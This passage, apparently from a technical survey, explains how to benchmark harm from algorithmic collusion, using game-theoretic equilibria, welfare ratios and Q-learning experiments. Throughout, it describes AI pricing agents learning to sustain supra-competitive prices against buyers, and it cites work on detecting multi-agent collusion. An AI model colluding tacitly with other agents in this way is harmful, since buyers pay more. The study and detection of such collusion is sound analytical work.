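Both 1.466 and 1.505 are one-shot equilibria of the game with 15 prices, so sellers charging either price are not making a mistake. When both charge 1.505, each earns 0.2363, and a seller that cut its price to 1.466 would earn 0.2362. Perfectly competitive programs could therefore score 12 per cent by charging the higher price, which accounts for most of the 18.5 per cent that the memoryless programs scored. The effect on measured harm is smaller but not trivial. At a price of 1.766, buyers lose 0.269 relative to the lower equilibrium and 0.233 relative to the higher one.

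Limiting the list of quantities sellers can choose from can affect individual sellers' profits without affecting buyers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two sellers who choose quantities. If any quantity is allowed, the equilibrium is 3 units each, with a profit of 9 each. If only whole numbers are allowed, there are two more equilibria, in which one seller produces 2 units and the other 4. Total output is 6 in all three equilibria, so buyers pay the same price. But with the linear demand that fits these figures, a seller's equilibrium profit can be 6, 9 or 12. An index for a single seller could use any of these profits as its zero point.

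Changing the list of prices also changes what the programs learn. With 100 prices over the same range, Δ in the main experiment fell from 85 to 70 per cent. With 15 prices starting just below cost, it fell to 61 per cent. Rounding errors in the benchmark are much too small to explain these drops, so a result from one list does not show how far such programs raise prices in general.

Random choices early in training cause another problem. The 15 prices average 1.70, so programs that pick from them at random earn more than Nash profits before they have learned anything. Calvano and colleagues therefore also use a moving benchmark when they track learning over time. This benchmark is the profit the programs would earn if they charged the Nash price whenever they were not experimenting.

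### Setting prices or setting quantities

The choice of stage game can matter far more than the list of prices. For example, two sellers offer an identical good that costs nothing to produce, and the market price is P = 1 − Q, where Q is the total number of units they sell. An analyst observes a price of 1/3, so sales are 2/3 and each seller earns 1/9.

If the firms set prices, buyers go to whichever is cheaper, and each firm gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches zero. Nash profit is then zero. A monopolist would charge 1/2 and sell 1/2, for a profit of 1/8 per seller. The index is

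Δ = (1/9 − 0) ÷ (1/8 − 0) ≈ 0.89.

If the firms set quantities, firm 1 chooses q_1 to maximise q_1(1 − q_1 − q_2), which requires 1 − 2q_1 − q_2 = 0. When both firms do this, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9. This Nash equilibrium is the observed outcome, so Δ is 0. The same prices and sales therefore suggest either almost complete collusion, with a harm to buyers of 0.278, or no collusion and no harm, depending on which game the firms are assumed to play.

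At lower prices, even the sign of Δ can differ. At a price of 1/4, Δ is 0.75 if the firms set prices and −1.25 if they set quantities.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses the same index for both kinds of game. For n sellers with demand P = a − Q and no costs, its quantity benchmarks are a/(n + 1) per seller at the Nash equilibrium and a/(2n) at the monopoly outcome. Two such experiments can produce the same Δ even though their zero points represent very different degrees of competition.

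Economists sometimes use a conduct parameter, θ, to summarise how firms compete. It measures how much of the monopoly markup rule they apply. *Industry Dynamics with Cartels* (2024), a study of container shipping, describes the usual scale, on which θ is 0 when price equals marginal cost, 1 when firms maximise joint profit, and equal to a firm's market share when firms set quantities independently. In the example, the markup is θ·Q, so a price of 1/3 implies a θ of 1/2. Each seller's market share is also 1/2, so this result fits independent quantity-setting, but it fits price-setters who partly collude equally well, and a single observation of price and sales can't distinguish the two.

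The shipping study infers marginal cost from a period it treats as competitive, then measures the cartel's markup over that cost. This avoids specifying the cartel's stage game, but requires assuming that price equalled marginal cost in the competitive period.

The best guide to the stage game is what firms commit to first. An online shop that posts a price and can reorder stock is setting prices. Firms that fix their output in advance and then accept whatever price clears the market are setting quantities.

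Capacity limits fall in between, and small details can matter. Deng and colleagues study two price-setters with the demand above, each able to supply at most 0.6 units, and report a Nash price of zero. This follows from their rule that the more expensive seller sells nothing, even when its rival cannot serve everyone. If customers turned away by the cheaper seller could buy from the other, a seller could charge 0.2 while its rival charged zero, sell at least 0.2 units and earn at least 0.04, so a price of zero would not be an equilibrium.

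### Wrong costs and wrong demand

Outside a simulation, an assessor has to estimate costs and demand. In the table below, the observed price is 1.766 in every row and only the assessor's assumptions change. The last row changes μ, which measures how different the two products seem to buyers.

| Assumed cost | Assumed μ | Nash price | Monopoly price | Δ at 1.766 | Harm to buyers at 1.766 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
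| 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.381 | 1.899 | 0.91 | 0.351 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.85 | 0.263 |
| 1.10 | 0.25 | 1.563 | 1.953 | 0.74 | 0.179 |
| 1.20 | 0.25 | 1.650 | 1.984 | 0.54 | 0.100 |
| 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.613 | 2.017 | 0.59 | 0.127 |

A 10 per cent error in cost changes the measured harm by about a third. The error moves the Nash price, at one end of the scale, about three times as far as the monopoly price at the other, so the two shifts don't cancel out. Firms also have an incentive to report high costs, because that makes their prices look more competitive.

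The error in μ would be hard to notice. Under the two demand curves, each seller serves 41.8 or 39.8 per cent of potential buyers at the observed price, a difference that noisy sales data could easily hide. Yet the calculated harm falls by about half, from 0.263 to 0.127. To tell the curves apart, the assessor would need to see how sales respond to price changes.

Copying benchmarks from one paper to another is risky for the same reason. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* takes its price-setting market from Calvano and colleagues but lists a marginal cost of zero instead of 1. With everything else unchanged, that makes the Nash price about 0.50 and the monopoly price about 1.73. A price of 1.473, which is competitive in the original market, would be close to the monopoly price in this one.

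### What an assessor should ask for

- **Evidence for the stage game.** The analyst should show what firms actually commit to first, and report the result under the main alternative. If Δ falls from 0.89 to 0, as in the example above, the choice of game is the real finding.
- **A full search for equilibria.** This means testing the proposed benchmark against every available price, not just nearby ones, and reporting any other equilibria. When agents choose from a list, the analyst should give Δ at each equilibrium on that list. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* does something similar by marking the level of its index that the list alone would produce.
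- **The cost at which the harm disappears.** In the running market, 1.766 would be the Nash price if each unit cost about 1.34. A finding of harm is fairly secure if nobody can defend a cost that high, and insecure if the firms' accounts allow it.
- **A test of the demand estimate.** The estimated curve should predict sales at prices that the analyst did not use to fit it. The analyst should then recompute the Nash and monopoly prices for every demand curve that fits about equally well.
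- **Control runs with the same agents.** If the agents still score well above zero when they have no memory or no interest in future profit, failure to learn may explain part of the main result. Individual sessions matter as well as averages, because an average can conceal price cycles and unequal prices.
- **A separate test of conduct.** *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) compares how well two price regressions fit the data, one built on the assumption that the suspected firms compete and the other on the assumption that they collude. The idea is that a firm's price responds differently to changes in a rival's product in the two cases. The test doesn't require estimates of demand and supply, so it provides a check when those are in doubt. It does assume that firms set prices, so it can't settle which stage game they are playing.

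## Using marginal cost or the social optimum

At the one-shot Nash price of 1.473, sellers in the running example already charge 47 per cent more than cost. Two stricter benchmarks include that margin in the harm. The first is price-taking competition, in which each seller treats the market price as given and keeps selling as long as the price covers its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The second is the social optimum, the outcome with the largest total surplus, whoever receives it.

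People often treat these standards as the same because they coincide in simple markets. In the running example, marginal cost is always 1, so price-takers charge 1. That price also maximises total surplus, because everyone who values a product at more than it costs to supply then buys something. The welfare theorems are general results of this kind. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* describes them as giving conditions for an efficient competitive equilibrium to exist. When those conditions fail, the standards may differ, so an analyst has to say which one they are using.

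Neither standard predicts what two sellers would do. If both charged 1, a seller that raised its own price to 1.32 would earn 0.069 instead of nothing.

### Where the two standards part

Suppose each seller also pays a fixed cost of 0.15 per potential buyer per round to stay open. Selling both products at 1 is still optimal, because the second product adds 0.171 to total surplus, more than its fixed cost. But at that price each seller would lose 0.15 and would eventually close unless someone subsidised it. The lowest price at which both break even is about 1.31. Buyers are 0.42 worse off at 1.766 than at this break-even price, and 0.724 worse off than at marginal cost. With a fixed cost of 0.20, selling only one product is optimal, even though both sellers would still make a profit at the Nash price.

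Pollution also makes the competitive price differ from the socially optimal one. If each unit did 0.20 of damage to neighbours, price-takers would still charge 1 because they don't pay for the damage, but the optimal price would be 1.20. *A Pricing Mechanism to Jointly Mitigate Market Power and Environmental Externalities* (2021) describes this problem in electricity, where competitive market clearing leaves out pollution and producers' market power causes a separate departure from the optimum.

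With capacity limits, the two standards can still agree, but the price exceeds the cost of producing a unit. Suppose each seller in the running market can serve at most 41.8 per cent of potential buyers. At a price of 1, demand for each product exceeds capacity, and the price that brings demand down to capacity is 1.766. Price-takers would charge that price, and it would also be the social optimum, so the measured harm would be zero. Oil is scarce in a similar way, because a barrel sold today can't be sold later. Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* that the price of oil would exceed the cost of extraction even in a perfectly competitive market. An analyst should check why capacity is limited. If the sellers agreed to keep it small, the benchmark should use the capacity they would have built independently.

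### Why the total loss looks small

Total surplus in the running market is 1.176 at the optimum, 1.161 at the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 1.092 at the observed prices. The agents' prices therefore reduce total surplus by 0.084, or 7 per cent, relative to the optimum. Buyers' surplus falls by 62 per cent, from 1.176 to 0.452, and most of that loss goes to the sellers.

The rest comes from lost sales, and the first sales lost are those that add the least to total surplus. Raising the price from 1 to 1.473 drives away about 5 per cent of potential buyers, most of whom valued the product at little more than its cost, so total surplus falls by 0.015. Raising it again to 1.766 drives away another 11 per cent, who valued the product at well above its cost, so total surplus falls by a further 0.069.

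The loss can be larger. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) studies a market where a platform and its sellers both exploit AI shopping agents. Total welfare falls by about a quarter, from 0.629 to 0.474. Consumers lose 0.112, the platform gains only 0.027, and sellers lose 0.070 because they compete over bids and manipulation.

Total surplus can also reveal losses that buyers' surplus misses. When sellers of an identical good have different costs, buyers' surplus depends only on the total amount sold, while total surplus also falls if a higher-cost seller makes it. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) studies pricing algorithms in such a market and notes that, if the cost difference is large, the inefficient firm would leave the market at the social optimum. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2017), in *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC*, estimate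 that the market power of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, wasted $105 billion to $163 billion between 1970 and 2014 by shifting production to more expensive sources.

### The price of anarchy and the price of collusion

Computer scientists usually express the distance from the optimum as a ratio. The price of anarchy, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced in 1999, is welfare at the optimum divided by welfare at the worst equilibrium. For games in which players minimize a quantity such as travel time, they invert the fraction so that 1 always means no loss. In the running market, the price of anarchy is 1.176 ÷ 1.161, or 1.013.

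Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler introduced the price of collusion for congestion games, in which players slow each other down by using the same roads or links. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (Wan, 2015) defines it as the total cost at the worst equilibrium after players form coalitions, divided by the total cost at the worst equilibrium without coalitions. Each coalition acts as a single player that minimises its members' combined cost.

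The corresponding ratio for the running market is welfare at the Nash equilibrium divided by welfare at the agents' prices, or 1.161 ÷ 1.092 = 1.063. This is a measured value, not a worst case. If the agents cooperated fully and charged 1.925, the ratio would be 1.159. Multiplying 1.013 by 1.063 gives 1.077, the ratio of welfare at the optimum to welfare at the agents' prices. *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks* (Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, 2010) similarly multiplies worst-case bounds on the two ratios to bound their product.

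Only the price of collusion isolates the effect of cooperation. The price of anarchy compares the optimum with the Nash equilibrium, so it would be 1.013 however the agents behaved. Replacing the Nash equilibrium with the observed outcome gives 1.077, but that figure combines the effect of cooperation with that of ordinary market power. The price of collusion and the price of anarchy both usually use total welfare, which can hide outsiders' losses. Dividing buyers' surplus at the Nash equilibrium (0.715) by buyers' surplus in the observed outcome (0.452) gives 1.58.

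### Cooperation on a congested road

Wan's 2015 paper gives an example with two roads between the same two places. If a share t of all traffic uses a road, the trip takes 10 + t on the long road or 1 + 10t on the short one. When each driver chooses the faster road, one in eleven takes the long road and both trips take 10.09. The social optimum is an even split, which has an average travel time of 8.25. The price of anarchy is therefore 10.09 ÷ 8.25, or 1.22.

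Now suppose half the drivers follow a routing service that minimises its members' combined travel time. Because the service accounts for the delay its members cause each other, it sends some of them along the long road.

| Who coordinates | Share on the long road | Members' average time | Other drivers' time | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9% | – | 10.09 | 10.09 |
| Half the drivers | 27% | 9.36 | 8.27 | 8.82 |
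| Everybody | 50% | 8.25 | – | 8.25 |

The price of collusion is 8.82 ÷ 10.09, or 0.87, so cooperation reduces the total cost. Outsiders gain even more than members because they all use the short road after the service moves some of its members off it. Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, proves that for any set of parallel roads whose delays rise smoothly and at a non-decreasing rate, everyone does better with coalitions than without them, and drivers outside the coalitions do best.

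The conclusion that collusion should lower the social cost in general, as Huang (2011) puts it in *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games*, depends on outsiders being able to change roads. Suppose one unit of drivers can use road A, where the delay is four times the traffic, or road B, where the delay equals the traffic. Four units of outsiders have to use B. If the drivers with a choice act separately, they all take A, and both roads have a delay of 4. If they cooperate, they move 0.4 units to B. Their own total delay falls from 4 to 3.2, but the outsiders' rises from 16 to 17.6. The combined delay rises from 20 to 20.8, so the price of collusion is 20.8 ÷ 20, or 1.04.

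Known bounds follow the same pattern. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that when delays rise linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of it, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 on any network. Bhaskar and colleagues proved that the price of collusion is at most 1 if everyone has the same origin and destination, delays are convex, and the network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side. With several origins and destinations, the price of collusion can exceed 1 even if delays are linear. Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler found no upper limit on it in some other games.

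Outsiders can lose even when the price of collusion is below 1. Zai and Berry (2026), in *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum*, trained programs to set prices for two wireless providers that share a band of spectrum. The Nash price is zero, which overcrowds the band. The programs learned to charge more, and the ratio of Nash welfare to welfare at the learned prices was 0.886, so total welfare rose by about 13 per cent. With the paper's demand and congestion functions, this ratio implies a price of about 0.07 and a fall in consumer surplus from 0.125 to about 0.108. Customers got faster service, but the improvement was worth less to them than the extra they paid.

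The same problem arises in markets where AI agents are the bidders. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Agents bid less than the prompt is worth to them, so the most suitable agent sometimes loses. Equilibrium welfare is at least 63 per cent of the optimum, and at least 82 per cent if a second agent always values the prompt at half the expected top value or more. Welfare means the agents' surplus plus the platform's revenue, because the model assumes that users pay exactly what a response is worth to them. If the agents agreed to let the most suitable one win with a bid near zero, welfare would reach its optimum, but the platform would lose almost all its revenue.

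### Two polluting producers

Cooperation can also help outsiders by reducing something harmful. In the earlier example, two firms choose quantities, with P = 1 − Q and no production costs. Here the firms are factories, and each unit they make does 0.6 of damage to neighbours. Each factory makes a third of a unit when they act independently and a quarter when they maximise their joint profit. Total surplus in the table is buyers' surplus plus profit minus damage.

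| Outcome | Output | Price | Buyers' surplus | Profit | Damage | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-taking | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.600 | −0.100 |
| One-shot Nash equilibrium | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.400 | 0.044 |
| Joint cut in output | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.075 |
| Social optimum | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.080 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.080 |

Price-taking competition is the worst outcome here, and the joint cut brings output close to the optimum. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, buyers lose 0.097 and neighbours gain 0.100. Total surplus rises by 0.031, of which the factories get 0.028.

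*Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination* (2025) separates the two effects with a formula. For a small change in output and no pollution tax, it reduces to

change in welfare = (price − marginal cost) × change in output − damage per unit × change in output.

With no production costs, a cut in output therefore helps as long as the price is below 0.6. The whole joint cut reduces total surplus if each unit causes less than about 0.42 of pollution damage. If the damage is between 0.42 and 0.58, total surplus rises but buyers lose more than neighbours gain, so outsiders as a group are worse off. Outsiders gain overall only if the damage is above 0.58.

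Even then, a tax of 0.4 per unit could do better, because it would lead the factories to produce the optimal amount without cooperating. If the tax revenue counts as the public's, outsiders would be 0.175 better off than under the joint cut. The cut helps the public only when compared with having no tax or limit on the pollution.

In a 2024 study of oil, Asker and colleagues estimate that market power kept 67.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere between 1970 and 2021, avoiding climate damage worth $4,073 billion. Output moved to fields with higher emissions per barrel, but the fall in total output had a much larger effect on emissions. The environmental gain was also much larger than the other welfare losses from market power, although the study doesn't estimate how much oil consumers lost. The benchmark is a perfectly competitive market, so the estimated reduction includes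 the effects of taxes, subsidies and other distortions as well as those of the cartel. The study is good evidence that restricting output can reduce damage, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from cooperation.

### Market power without cooperation

Critics object that both standards count losses from market power the agents would have had anyway. In the running market, buyers lose 0.724 compared with prices at cost, but they would already lose 0.461 of that at the one-shot Nash price. Both standards would therefore attribute nearly two-thirds of the harm to two agents that had never cooperated.

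The reply is that outsiders' losses are real whatever caused them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses a similar argument to drop secrecy and intention from its definition of collusion, since victims are harmed with or without them. It still requires the agents to communicate, explicitly or implicitly, so its argument doesn't extend to sellers acting alone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) provides a better example. It studies employers and others that choose the same source of advice because it is the most accurate. Society can lose when they all do so, even though nobody cooperated. The paper proves that the price of anarchy is at most 2, which means that at most half the possible welfare is lost.

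The reply gives the right figure for outsiders' total loss, but cooperation caused only part of it, so the objection is also correct. Making the agents compete would recover 0.263 for buyers in the running market. Recovering the other 0.461 would take a different remedy, such as price regulation, and bringing in more sellers might recover some of it.

The objection is much weaker if the agents' cooperation created their market power. If they had worked together to keep a third seller out, the Nash price for two sellers would be partly a result of cooperation, and using that price as the benchmark would understate the harm.

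## Choosing among many equilibria

The one-shot Nash equilibrium describes a single round played in isolation. Pricing agents that meet thousands of times are playing a repeated game, so an equilibrium of that game seems a natural benchmark. The repeated game has a great many equilibria, with prices from barely above cost to well beyond the monopoly level. An analyst therefore needs a rule for picking one, and the choice of rule largely determines the measured harm.

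### How patience sustains a high price

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gives the simplest version of the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them a higher payoff than a one-shot Nash equilibrium does. They stick to that outcome until someone departs from it, and then play the one-shot equilibrium forever.

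How patient they must be follows from comparing two streams of profit. Let π_C be a seller's profit per round from cooperating, π_D the most it can earn in one round by departing while its rival cooperates, and π_N its one-shot Nash profit. With a weight of δ on the next round's profit, cooperating forever is worth π_C/(1 − δ), and departing is worth π_D + δ·π_N/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

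δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) ÷ (π_D − π_N).

In the running example, each seller earns 0.3375 per round at the monopoly price of 1.925. A seller that undercuts this price does best by charging 1.662, which earns it 0.4117 for one round. The one-shot Nash profit is 0.2229, so the condition becomes δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) ÷ (0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. At the observed price of 1.766, the minimum δ is only 0.23.

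Real sellers easily meet this condition if they change prices often. If a round lasts a day and money earns 10 per cent a year, δ is about 0.9997. δ is lower if the market might close before the next round, but the chance of closure would have to be above one half to rule out monopoly pricing.

The condition shows which prices agents can sustain, but agents may fail to find them. In one control run, Calvano and colleagues set δ to 0.35. A price of 1.766 was still sustainable in theory, but their programs charged well below that. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes algorithmic pricing as a way of selecting one of these many equilibria. It adds that always charging a high price, whatever the rival does, is not an equilibrium, because the rival could undercut without being punished.

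### Equilibria with less than one-shot profit

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that patient players can also sustain outcomes that are worse for them than the one-shot equilibrium. The lower limit is each player's minimax payoff, the lowest that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. With two players, any feasible outcome that gives both more than their minimax payoffs can be sustained as a subgame perfect equilibrium when δ is close enough to 1. Subgame perfect means that the players would want to carry out the threatened punishments if one of them deviated.

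With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition, because players may need a reward for punishing others. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players always receive the same payoff, so rewarding one rewards all. Every subgame perfect equilibrium of that game gives each player at least 1/4, although any two players could hold the third player's payoff to zero.

A version of their two-player construction works in the running market. Suppose both agents charge 1.20 and earn 0.098 each, less than half the one-shot Nash profit. If either charges anything else, both charge 1 in the next round as punishment, earn nothing, and then go back to 1.20. If either charges a different price in the punishment round, that round is repeated.

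The best departure from 1.20 is a price of 1.37, which gains 0.023 now and costs 0.098 in the next round. During the punishment, the best departure earns 0.069 now but delays the return to 1.20, which again costs 0.098 in the next round. Neither departure is profitable if δ is at least about 0.70, so this is an equilibrium even though the agents punish each other for charging too much.

The table gives the patience needed to sustain each of several prices. The figure for 1.20 uses the one-round punishment, and those for prices above 1.473 use permanent reversion to the one-shot equilibrium.

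| Price both charge | Profit per seller | Sufficient δ | Consumer surplus | Harm at 1.766 with this benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.098 | 0.70 | 0.978 | 0.526 |
| 1.473 | 0.223 | any | 0.715 | 0.263 |
| 1.766 | 0.320 | 0.23 | 0.452 | 0 |
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.39 | 0.327 | −0.125 |
| 2.08 | 0.320 | 0.59 | 0.225 | −0.227 |

At the δ of 0.95 used in the main experiment, all five prices are equilibrium outcomes of the repeated game, so the fact that a price is an equilibrium doesn't show that it is competitive.

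All this assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If the two agents did know, they would charge 1.473 in that round whatever had happened before. Threats about the last round would then be empty, so the agents would also charge 1.473 in the round before it, and so on back to the start. But Fudenberg and Maskin prove that even a small chance of facing a player who cooperates until the other defects can keep cooperation going for most of a long but finite game. So a known end date is a poor reason to assume that agents would have competed.

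### Rules for picking one equilibrium

The simplest rule is to repeat the one-shot Nash equilibrium in every round, which gives a price of 1.473 in the running market.

A second rule is to use a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which agents react only to the payoff-relevant state, meaning facts that directly affect profits from now on, such as a rival's price that is still in force or the stock left in a warehouse. An expired price doesn't count, so agents can't punish each other for it. Maskin and Tirole defend this restriction in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* by pointing out that in ordinary repeated games a firm reacts to past prices only because other firms do. In the running market, both sellers choose new prices at the same moment and nothing carries over from the previous round, so in the only Markov perfect equilibrium they charge the one-shot price of 1.473 every round.

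An analyst could instead choose the equilibrium that is best for outsiders. Suppose neither seller can price below cost. A seller whose rival charges 1 can still earn 0.069, so 0.069 is the minimax payoff, and patient sellers can sustain any common price between about 1.14 and 2.80. Measured against a benchmark price of 1.14, the harm from a price of 1.766 is 0.585. This is a useful upper bound on the harm, but it is hard to believe that two sellers would have kept prices at 1.14 by punishing each other for raising them.

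Reporting the whole range of results, instead of choosing one equilibrium, is informative only after some other rule has excluded most of the equilibria. Over the same set of common prices, the results range from a harm of 0.585 to a benefit of 0.432, which doesn't even show whether buyers lost.

### When sellers take turns

The Markov rule narrows the choice less when something does carry over from one round to the next. Maskin and Tirole study two firms that sell an identical good and take turns setting prices, each of which stays in force for two rounds. When a firm sets its price, the state is the price the other firm has already posted. In their example, demand is 1 − p, production costs nothing, and the available prices are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. The monopoly price is 1/2, and if both firms charge it, each earns 0.125 per round.

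For patient firms, keeping the price at 1/2 forever is Markov perfect. If one firm cuts its price to 1/3, it earns 0.222 in that round, but its rival then cuts to 1/6. The first firm can end the price war by returning to 1/2, and its rival follows one round later. Over these three rounds, the first firm earns 0.222 in total, less than the 0.375 it would have earned by staying at 1/2. The rival is reacting only to a price that is still in force and trying to win back customers, although its response looks like a punishment.

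A price cycle known as an Edgeworth cycle is also Markov perfect in the same market. The firms undercut each other one step at a time, from 2/3 down to zero. At zero, each firm waits for the other to raise its price, because whoever raises its price first loses a round of sales and gets undercut. A very patient firm keeps its price at zero with probability 0.3 and otherwise jumps to 5/6, after which the undercutting begins again.

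Buyers' surplus averages 0.306 per round under the cycle, compared with 0.125 at the steady price. An analyst who observes a steady price of 1/2 and uses a Markov perfect benchmark would therefore measure harm of 0.181 if the benchmark is the cycle, or zero if it is the steady price.

Other equilibria are possible too. With closely spaced prices and patient firms, Maskin and Tirole show that a steady price can be Markov perfect if it yields at least four-sevenths of the monopoly profit, or two-thirds if it is above the monopoly price. With this demand curve, this includes every price from about 0.17 to 0.79. In a symmetric cycle, the firms together earn at least about half the monopoly profit. The Markov rule thus excludes prices near cost, which are the prices the one-shot benchmark would give in this market.

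Maskin and Tirole also propose choosing among the Markov equilibria by asking which one would survive if the firms could always renegotiate and move to another equilibrium that both preferred. For patient firms, the only symmetric equilibrium that passes this test keeps the price at the monopoly level. The test may well predict what firms that can talk to each other would do, but it is useless as a benchmark for harm from cooperation, because it assumes the cooperation that the analyst is trying to measure.

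The timing of price changes matters as much as the rule. If the same firms must set prices simultaneously, the Markov rule brings the price down to cost or a step or so above it. But when Maskin and Tirole let firms choose when to move, patient firms end up taking turns. The order of moves may itself help keep prices high, and an analyst who takes it as given builds any such effect into the benchmark. The choice of game matters too. In a companion model where firms take turns setting capacity, there is only one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, and it becomes more competitive as firms become more patient.

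### Klein's competitive benchmark

Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs into this turn-taking market. The competitive benchmark is an approximation to the most competitive Edgeworth cycle. Klein rejected the one-shot outcome, with prices at cost or one step above, because patient firms that take turns could earn more.

In this cycle, a firm that finds the price at zero immediately raises its own to 2/3. Its rival undercuts to 1/2, and the price then falls to 1/3, 1/6 and zero. The firms' joint profits over the five rounds are 0, 0.250, 0.222, 0.139 and 0, an average of 0.0611 per firm per round.

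| Benchmark in the turn-taking market | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus | Harm at a steady price of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both price at cost | 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Both price one step above cost | 0.069 | 0.347 | 0.222 |
| Klein's cycle | 0.061 | 0.339 | 0.214 |
| Maskin and Tirole's cycle | 0.065 | 0.306 | 0.181 |
| Steady monopoly price | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

As Klein says, the cycle is a conservative benchmark compared with pricing at cost, because it sets a higher bar for calling profits collusive. But with only seven prices, two firms that always charge 1/6 earn slightly more than they would in the cycle. Klein classes a run as a collusive equilibrium if profits exceed the benchmark and neither program could do better against the other's strategy. A pair that settled at 1/6 would meet that definition even though 1/6 is a one-shot Nash price. The anomaly disappears with a finer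 list of 25 prices, where the same cycle earns 0.076 per firm and charging one step above cost earns only 0.020.

Of 1,000 runs with seven prices, 667 ended in a collusive equilibrium, and 241 of these were at the monopoly level, far above any of the competitive benchmarks. When Klein forced one program to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices fell for a few rounds and then returned to 1/2, and the cut left that program worse off overall. With a low enough δ, the programs consistently settled on the one-shot outcome.

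With 25 possible prices, the programs rarely settled on an equilibrium. Most ended in cycles in which the same program always made the costly move of raising its price again and the other took advantage of it. Average profits were still above the benchmark. A cycle alone is therefore not evidence of competition, since both the benchmark and the suspect outcome can be cycles. They differ in the average price buyers pay, which the analyst needs to measure over complete cycles.

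Klein in effect combined two of the rules, first limiting the candidates to Markov perfect equilibria and then choosing one of the best for buyers. This order is sensible as long as readers understand the result as harm relative to the most competitive outcome in that class. The other Markov perfect equilibria belong in the report too, because the theory does not imply that firms would have reached the most competitive one.

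### When a single round has several equilibria

Using the repeated one-shot equilibrium as the benchmark is an incomplete rule when the one-shot game has several equilibria. Suppose two agents each choose one of two districts to serve. Each earns 3 if they choose different districts and 1 if they choose the same one. If they choose different districts, neither gains by switching, since its profit would fall from 3 to 1. Dividing the market is therefore a one-shot Nash equilibrium, and an analyst who uses it as the benchmark finds no harm when they do so.

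The finding would be the same if the agents had openly agreed on the division. The agreement would settle who goes where, but neither agent would need a threat to keep to it. A shared signal, such as a public coin toss, could also settle who goes where.

In another equilibrium, each agent picks a district at random with equal odds. They end up together half the time and earn 2 each on average. This is a reasonable guess at what two identical agents would do in a single round with no way to coordinate.

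Buyers' losses depend on demand. Suppose that demand is linear and identical in the two districts, that production costs nothing, and that agents sharing a district charge the same price. Given the profits above, buyers' surplus is then 1.50 in a district with one agent, 3.73 in a district with two, and zero in a district with none. Buyers get 3.00 in total when the agents divide the market, which is 0.37 less than the 3.37 they get on average in the random equilibrium.

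That is still small, because the stage game lets each agent serve only one district. Suppose an agent could also serve the second district for an extra cost F. It would gain at least 1 − F, whatever its rival did. If F is below 1, both agents would serve both districts, and buyers would receive 7.46. Buyers would then lose 4.46 if the agents divided the market. Dividing it would also no longer be a one-shot equilibrium, so the agents would have to cooperate in some way to maintain it.

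Before accepting that a division is harmless, an analyst should find out why each agent stays in one district. One good reason is that a van can cover only one area in a day. But if the agents stay apart because of a setting the firms chose for that purpose, the benchmark should remove the setting.

### Letting the learning process choose

Another way to choose among equilibria is to pick the one the agents would learn to play. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, work out which one that is for one family of learning rules.

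Time is divided into long blocks. During a block, each firm holds a fixed belief about how its rivals will act and plays almost the best response to it. At the end, the firm may test the belief against what it has observed. If the belief fails, the firm draws a new one at random. If it passes, the firm usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is between 0 and 1, V is the total discounted profit the firm expects, and f increases with V. A firm that expects higher profit is therefore less likely to replace a belief that has passed.

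For example, suppose ξ is 0.01 and f(V) is V. If both firms expect a profit of 2, each experiments with probability 0.0001 after passing a test. If one expects 5 and the other 1, the firm expecting 1 experiments with probability 0.01. The unequal outcome is therefore about 50 times as likely to break up, even though its total profit is higher. As ξ approaches zero, the firms spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria where the profit of the lowest-earning firm is as high as possible.

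Wang and Wu apply this to Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities. They assume that some combination of quantities gives every firm a higher profit than the one-shot equilibrium. If firms are patient, remember enough past rounds and observe each other's output accurately, suitable settings of the learning rule guarantee that the lowest profit ends up above the lowest one-shot profit. With identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. Playing the one-shot quantities forever remains an equilibrium, but the learning process doesn't select it.

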